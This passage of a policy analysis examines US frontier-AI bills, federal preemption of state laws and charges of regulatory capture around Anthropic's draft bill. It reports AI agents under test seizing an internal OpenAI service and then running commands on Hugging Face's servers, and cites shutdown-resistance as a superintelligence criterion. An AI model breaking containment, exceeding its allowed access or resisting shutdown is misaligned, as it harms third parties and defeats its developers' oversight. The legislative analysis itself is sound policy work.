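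Under the second test, an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI had never offered the research model to anyone, so it had earned nothing from it. The bill also covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", Broadband Breakfast reports, and this attack began in a structured test. Hugging Face could argue that its own servers were outside the test, but OpenAI would still not meet the revenue requirement.

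The bill might not have covered even GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, which had no sales in 2025 because OpenAI first offered it to customers in June 2026. If the bill counts each model as a separate system and uses calendar years, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, the period when outsiders know least about it. Counting all of a company's models together would fix this.

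The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the research model if the model used more than 10^26 operations. The bill applies to training and internal use, and its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control" with no exception for tests. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had seized an internal service. The bill does not define loss of control, but if this counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

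The Commerce Secretary could then have ordered OpenAI to suspend the tests or run them only with certain safeguards. But the Secretary would first have had to find a risk of catastrophic harm, as the bill defines it. That would have been difficult in three days, when the only evidence was a report about a software package service. The bill would have been more useful afterwards, because the government could have ordered a special assessment. The assessor would have had a legal right to unredacted records, including the training records that METR and Redwood could not examine.

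Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would already have been working at OpenAI. They would have had to approve this test only if "internal deployment" includes a model still under evaluation. The liability rule fits the case better, since the agents did something OpenAI had not intended and harmed a third party. Hugging Face could have claimed the cost of its repairs.

Schiff's MONITOR bill has the strictest rule on release, but it would have had no effect here because OpenAI did not plan to release the model. Other parts of the bill might have helped if they put independent monitors inside the companies during development. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called for a law requiring such monitors.

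### From one national rule to a federal floor

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt every state rule in a field, or only those weaker than the federal rule, which leaves states free to adopt stricter ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but narrower proposals soon followed.

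Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the preemption covered rules on training, evaluation and release, while states could still enforce consumer protection and other general laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the clause drew more opposition than any other part of the draft. In a Roll Call story reprinted by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that it turned a floor into "a federal ceiling".

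The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would still have displaced the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the sponsor's summary included no three-year limit on this clause. Trahan's November revision would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal law does.

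California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. Either version of the FRONTIER Act would replace that deadline with a 72-hour one. Newsom's panel now wants a 48-hour deadline, which the July version would have prevented California from adopting but the revision would allow.

Supporters of a single national rule say that differing state laws burden developers without making anyone safer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, as saying it covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. That weakens the argument about burden, because those companies can afford to follow several sets of rules. A better argument is that models are released nationally, so if California could block one, people in Texas might lose it too without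 having had a vote on the decision.

Under a floor, courts would also have to compare the laws duty by duty, because it isn't always obvious which is weaker. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $700 million on AI over three years could be a large developer under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act. Only California's law would then require a safety framework from it, but the federal deadline for reporting incidents would be shorter.

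Lieu has said he would accept preemption once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but he rejects a ceiling. The SAFE draft takes the same approach, and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). State protections therefore have some Republican support, although the administration still objects to rules that might slow the industry.

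### A ban on superintelligence and charters for AI companies

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has a much wider target. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department could regulate it. Companies would then need the department's permission to resume. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department could adjust its definition of advanced AI as the technology changes, and that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

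Deciding what counts as superintelligence would be difficult. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Current models already do the first two to some extent. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban might not apply until a very dangerous system existed, but if one were enough, it could cover products already on sale. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January.

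Other members of Congress have focused on recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place. The much milder Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track to what extent AI systems do AI research on their own, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would regulate whole AI companies through charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Companies would have to put union and public-interest representatives on their boards, and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them.

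A charter could constrain a reckless laboratory before it trained anything dangerous. But the framework does not define an "AI company", so a firm that sells scheduling software with a chatbot might need a charter. Many of the framework's conditions concern market power and workers' rights, which are worth debating but have little to do with whether a model can attack a power grid. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill.

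### Cost, capacity and political control

Audits are cheap for the companies the bills target. If a year's assessment took 20 people and cost $10 million, that would be about 0.3 percent of the annual AI spending of a company at the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold. Delay is much more expensive. If a new model would earn $20 million a day, waiting 60 days for approval would cost the developer $1.2 billion in sales. These amounts are invented, but they suggest that cost is a serious objection to MONITOR's licensing and a weak one to the FRONTIER Act's audits.

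A staff shortage would affect the bills differently. An understaffed licensing office would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Congress could let developers proceed if the office misses a deadline, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a check is only as strong as the agency running it. The FRONTIER Act moves most of the work to private assessors, which still have to be found and licensed. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough assessors and how independent they were.

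The hardest objection to the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE draft is that a president could use them to punish a company that had criticised him or to protect one that had supported him. Both give the power to stop a model to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary would appoint that official and would not have to follow the advice.

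But the administration already has much of this power without the safeguards. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's framework for frontier models "voluntary" in name only. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would need written reasons and would go to Congress. This would limit private requests like those OpenAI and Anthropic received in 2026, unless officials gave another reason, such as export control.

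Licensing offers less protection against favouritism than the FRONTIER Act, under which an official who wants to stop a model has to issue an order and defend it. With licensing, the official may only have to leave an application unanswered. MONITOR would therefore need firm deadlines and a right of appeal.

### Votes in the new Congress

Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

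Democrats will control both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which can delay a bill indefinitely. That looks achievable, since Republicans such as Hawley already support strict rules.

President Trump's veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger regulation, thinks winning those votes would be hard at the current level of public concern and might require weakening the rules until they were of little use.

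Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Lieu will join the House leadership and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, will enter the House with his own plan for independently verified safety standards.

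Narrower measures have better prospects. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might win enough votes in both parties to override a veto. Congress could also add provisions to a bill the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and Wiblin's first choice is funding for CAISI. This funding would impose no duties on developers, but all the larger bills except Lieu's depend on the Commerce Department having people who can judge a frontier model.

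## Companies that ask to be regulated, and the charge of regulatory capture

In autumn 2026 Anthropic went beyond asking Congress for rules by writing a federal bill and showing it privately to a few congressional offices. Critics called this regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape regulation to serve themselves at the public's expense. Some of them thought the rules would burden Anthropic's competitors too heavily, while others thought they would be too lenient on Anthropic.

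### What would prove capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can subsidise firms, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or help firms fix prices. Suppose a rule is worth $50 million to each of four companies and costs 200 million customers $1 each. The companies will lobby hard for it, and hardly any customers will lobby against it to save a dollar. For AI, the favours to look for are barriers to entry, such as a licence only rich companies can afford, and limits on substitutes, such as free open-weight models.

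Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules win public support. In a 1983 article he described "bootleggers and Baptists", who both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable argument, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups would have disagreed about the details, since bootleggers did not want a crackdown on illegal sales. A company's influence is therefore likely to show more in a bill's details than in its stated purpose.

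Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, which may be a reason to repeal the law. In weak capture, the regulation still helps but less than it should, which is a reason to repair it.

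Looser definitions make the charge too easy to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, a charity that persuades Congress to fund a vaccine has captured Congress. The article gives better reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this can happen without corruption.

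### Too heavy for rivals or too light for the authors

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, is the best-known critic of Anthropic's influence on regulation. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August 2026 comparing Amodei's proposed regulator to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would have to queue in the same way while China went ahead.

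Critics on the other side fear weak rules. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (June 2025) warned of a federal law, written by the industry, that would require some basic disclosures and stop states from asking for more. They compare it to 2019, when many people wanted to ban police use of facial recognition and Microsoft supported a milder law in Washington state. That law passed and, by their account, relied on optional audits and consultation.

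*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts were less worried about heavy rules than about capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, in which companies help decide which problems and remedies officials discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. These counts reflect the opinions of a small group and do not measure how well any channel works, but they suggest that looking only at lobbying would miss much of the companies' influence. Anthropic's warnings about its own models, for example, affect the agenda even when no lobbyist is involved.

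The accusations that a law burdens smaller rivals and that it is too weak can both be true. A law could require reports that cost a large company little and a small one a lot, without stopping anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Congress should exempt more firms or make compliance cheaper if the rules burden rivals, and strengthen the rules if they are too weak.

### What the companies have supported and paid for

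OpenAI's record before 2026 fits the charge of wanting weak rules. Eight days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. In June TIME reported that OpenAI had earlier urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. By 2025 OpenAI was proposing that federal requirements on AI companies be entirely voluntary, according to Brennan and colleagues. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

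OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. In June it published a federal blueprint that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four pending Californian bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Endorsing particular bills is better evidence of sincerity than praising regulation in general, because legislators can hold the company to it. But the Hugging Face attack had made stricter laws more likely by then, so OpenAI may also have wanted a say in them.

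OpenAI has still said little about enforcement. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an adjustable limit on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had controlled the risks at one level before moving to the next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman explain neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

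Anthropic has supported more laws than OpenAI, though not always in their original form. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, including narrower powers for the state to act before harm occurred. After the legislature accepted many of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that without legal transparency requirements, competition might lead laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. OpenAI suggested that California accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of its own rules. Anthropic had to change little to comply with SB 53, because it already published much of what the law requires. In 2026 Anthropic backed an AI safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to its wording and preferred the approach in Illinois, according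 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Anthropic's 2025 campaign against federal preemption is harder to explain as self-interest, because a company that wanted only light rules would have welcomed preemption. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the company angered White House officials by lobbying members of Congress to preserve state AI laws.

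Both sides have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, including money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman personally. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the midterm campaigns and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

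Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). This spending shows intent and effort, but Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires an accuser to show what the lobbying achieved.

### Why a selfish motive does not refute a proposal

Even if Amodei wanted regulation only to hurt his competitors, Mythos Preview would still have completed AISI's simulated attack, and OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. Whether a law would reduce such dangers depends on what it requires, not on why its supporters want it, just as the effect of Sunday closing laws on drunkenness did not depend on who profited from them.

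A company's motives matter more when people have to rely on its word. AISI is a government body, so its results would be credible even if every AI company had something to gain from them. Anthropic's figures for how fast its own research is going deserve more caution, especially because most of the evidence is secret.

The same question applies to critics such as Sacks, who co-founded a venture capital firm. Venture capitalists do well when start-ups face fewer rules. That does not refute his claim that a threshold is too low. Readers can check that claim by looking at whom the threshold would cover.

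Sacks also questions whether the companies need a law at all. In a post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were the frontier, and said that customers and the threat of product-liability suits already gave them reason to. He has a point about anything a company can do alone at reasonable cost, and Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that some restraint needs no law. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Sacks also objects to letting the two companies suspend antitrust law and form a "cartel", which leaves legislation as the more acceptable way to slow several companies at once.

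### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Most of the argument was over the government's power to stop a model, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes.

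The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

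Suppose an outside evaluator concludes that a new model would let amateurs shut down hundreds of hospitals. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Officials would then have to prepare their own detailed case for a judge, and customers could keep using the model until the judge ruled. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the officials or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, complains that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

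Specialists who read the draft disagreed about how bad it was. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the legal scholar who, with Ball, had argued for regulating companies instead of models, called it "astonishingly bad", according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said its main weaknesses were that officials could write almost no new rules under it and that its emergency power was limited, but he preferred its provisions on continuing audits and auditors' access to information. Calvin thought passing it would leave people less protected than they are under existing law.

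Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for the weak emergency power. A president who disliked an AI company could abuse the power to shut down its models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But thezvi writes that Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

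### Anthropic's reply and the November principles

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. He promised clearer limits on preemption and said Anthropic was still working on how to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

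Cimino defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying they came from California law. They do, but that law, SB 53, mostly uses them to determine which risks a developer has to assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft also uses them to limit when the government can act. A threshold that is acceptable for deciding what goes in a report may be too high for deciding when to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act sets similar figures for its emergency orders, so Anthropic did not invent this use of them.

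The Hugging Face attack would not have come near those figures, and thezvi says it would not have triggered the thresholds, although it plainly deserved a report. But Cimino says the draft does require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the attack, though the government could not have used the draft's emergency power to stop the test.

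In his November essay, six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a different position on most of the disputed points. The table compares the essay with the two earlier proposals. The draft's column is based on Hashim, CNA and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, and the last column is based on UA.News and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A dash means that neither of these last two accounts mentions the point.

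| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Several options, including a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk of mass harm, with a court order | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities |
| Who evaluates | Independent bodies, possibly licensed | Bodies that register and certify themselves | Government or licensed bodies, plus evaluators embedded in the company |
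| Who pays them | Preferably a common industry fund or the government | The developer, if the fee does not depend on the result | — |
| State laws | Congress may displace some, but only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework | Federal law replaces state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Federal law sets a minimum and states can go further in many areas |
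| Keeping rules current | An agency reviews coverage every year | Officials cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | An agency sets capability thresholds |

Cimino says the October draft already let a court halt internal use as well as release. More importantly, under the November principles the government would no longer have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. It could stop a model because its safeguards did not match its abilities, which is easier to establish in time.

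Principles are easier to write than a bill, though, and Congress votes on bills. On 30 November, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his lobbyists had been pushing for. Anthropic could answer by publishing a revised draft bill that includes the November terms and asking Congress to pass it.

### Who is exempt

Anthropic's June framework combines a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a financial threshold of $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The rules would cover Anthropic but not most start-ups, whereas a company trying to burden small competitors would want the opposite.

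Sacks nevertheless argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is far too low. He estimates that leading models use about 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also warns that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size (trains it a little further for its own purposes) would presumably take on all the duties, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

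If the draft bill dropped the framework's money test, Sacks has found a serious fault. If the bill kept the test, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a small research budget would be exempt whatever model it used, and Sacks would be wrong. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the test as part of the framework but does not say whether the bill includes it.

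Even with the money test, a software company that earned $600 million from AI and fine-tuned an open-weight model might be covered, because the framework does not define how much further training makes a company a model's developer. The EU solved this problem by counting only modifications that use more than a third of the original compute, and Congress could copy that rule. Raising the threshold to 10^27, as Sacks's estimate implies, would exempt too much, because a company could spend more than $1 billion on training and stay below it, at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for the European threshold. Sacks said in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

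Companies just above the threshold for regulation have the best reason to complain. If an annual evaluation cost $10 million, it would take 2 percent of a company's revenue at $500 million a year, but 0.02 percent at $50 billion. This difference could help the largest laboratories compete with their nearest challengers, even if nobody intended it.

### Who pays and who evaluates

The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, which had reopened European markets to them. When Congress strengthened inspection in 1906, Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for it, but they wanted the government to keep paying. Malone News recounts that the packers won, and that the law also extended federal requirements to their smaller competitors. The law gave the public safer meat while also subsidizing the large packers.

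Anthropic's draft would have AI developers pay for evaluations, which spares taxpayers but gives evaluators a reason to please the developers. The draft would bar a developer from tying the fee to an evaluation's result, but the developer could still hire someone else the next year. An evaluator with three clients that each pay $10 million would lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, since the draft requires no government licence.

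The evidence of capture is strongest here, because Anthropic had already proposed a better system. Its June framework warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests pooled funding, ratings for evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases. The October draft reportedly left these out. Fear of a hostile president might explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to approve shutdowns, but a pooled fund would give the president little power over the company. Cimino says Anthropic hadn't finished working out the details, which is possible, but it could then have left the question open for Congress instead of letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

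A levy proportional to revenue would solve both payment problems. At 0.02 percent, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $100,000 and one with $50 billion would pay $10 million. The money would go into a fund, and a public body would assign the evaluators. Taxpayers would not subsidise the industry, smaller firms would pay less, and no evaluator would depend on pleasing a particular client.

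Sacks objects that some evaluators are too close to Anthropic. He told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent", citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's published work gives some reason to doubt that it is lenient with the company, since it rejected the evidence behind one of Anthropic's risk conclusions, although it accepted the conclusion. But the public should not have to infer an evaluator's independence from its unfavourable reviews. The June framework would require evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings and employment, which would let people check Sacks's claim.

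### What the draft would displace

The draft would have replaced the main provisions of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft did not meet that condition, because its rules on evaluators and blocking were weaker than the framework's. Bores adds that some of the draft's provisions, including its deadlines for reporting incidents, are weaker than those in existing state laws.

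The draft might also have weakened powers that states already have. According to Hashim, Anthropic wrote it to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI had asked a court to halt its testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. If the draft had been law, OpenAI could have argued that no state court could issue such an order.

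The draft did less for its author on liability. Sacks accuses the companies of wanting a regulatory process to replace product liability, which would benefit them greatly because a company could then answer a lawsuit by showing its certificate. But Anthropic wrote in its framework that compliance should give no immunity, Cimino says the draft preserves state common law on liability, and Amodei repeated the principle in November. These positions make it unlikely that Anthropic was seeking only its own protection.

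The preemption clause would have helped OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic. It therefore supports the charge that Anthropic sought weak rules for the whole industry, not the charge that it wanted to burden its rivals. Even so, calling the draft a case of capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard is premature, because Congress has not enacted it and policy has not changed. It was at most an attempt at capture, and Anthropic began revising the draft as soon as it became public.

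The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture charge more generally. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are wary of the industry. Public debate does make capture harder, but Anthropic's draft was private until someone leaked it.

### Cheap open-weight rivals

Some critics think that American companies talk about safety to protect themselves from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Open-weight models cost less to run and are only months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

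Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the companies' calls to slow down "very suspicious". She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of their safety views are genuine, but he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

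The proposals differ in their commercial effect. A waiting period for American companies alone would help their Chinese competitors, while export controls would hold those competitors back. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and act more firmly against the distillation of rivals' models, according to InfoCom. These measures would directly help Anthropic's business. They may also give American companies time to be careful, as he argues, but Congress should ask for separate evidence of that rather than accept the measures as part of a safety package.

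A duty to test models and report incidents would not ban open weights, but a duty to monitor users after release could ban them in practice, because developers cannot monitor how a model is used once it runs on someone else's computer. thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse. If that is right, lawmakers have to choose between the two, and any limit they set on open models will help closed companies, whatever its purpose. They could keep that advantage small by limiting only models that fail a test for a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, so that open models that pass can still compete freely.

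### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding from outside the industry, stronger transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymaking for outside groups. Expertise may matter most, because if CAISI had enough people who could evaluate a frontier model, officials would not need to take a company's word for where a threshold should be.

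Congress could, at little cost, require its members to disclose any legislative text they receive from companies and name the company that wrote it. After Politico published Anthropic's draft, critics found faults in it within days, and Anthropic promised to fix some of them. If the draft had stayed private until a late-night vote, those faults might have become law.

Limits on officials moving to the companies they regulate would help too. But few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the developers. A two-year ban on taking a job at an AI company could discourage some of the best candidates from joining the regulator. Congress could offset this with higher pay, or apply the ban only to officials who make decisions about a particular company.

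Other industries might also try to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies could all want protection from competition by AI, and that technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers against rivals in recent decades. An agency with broad powers over AI could do much more to protect these groups from competition, for example by restricting chatbots that give legal advice, than one that can act only on cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
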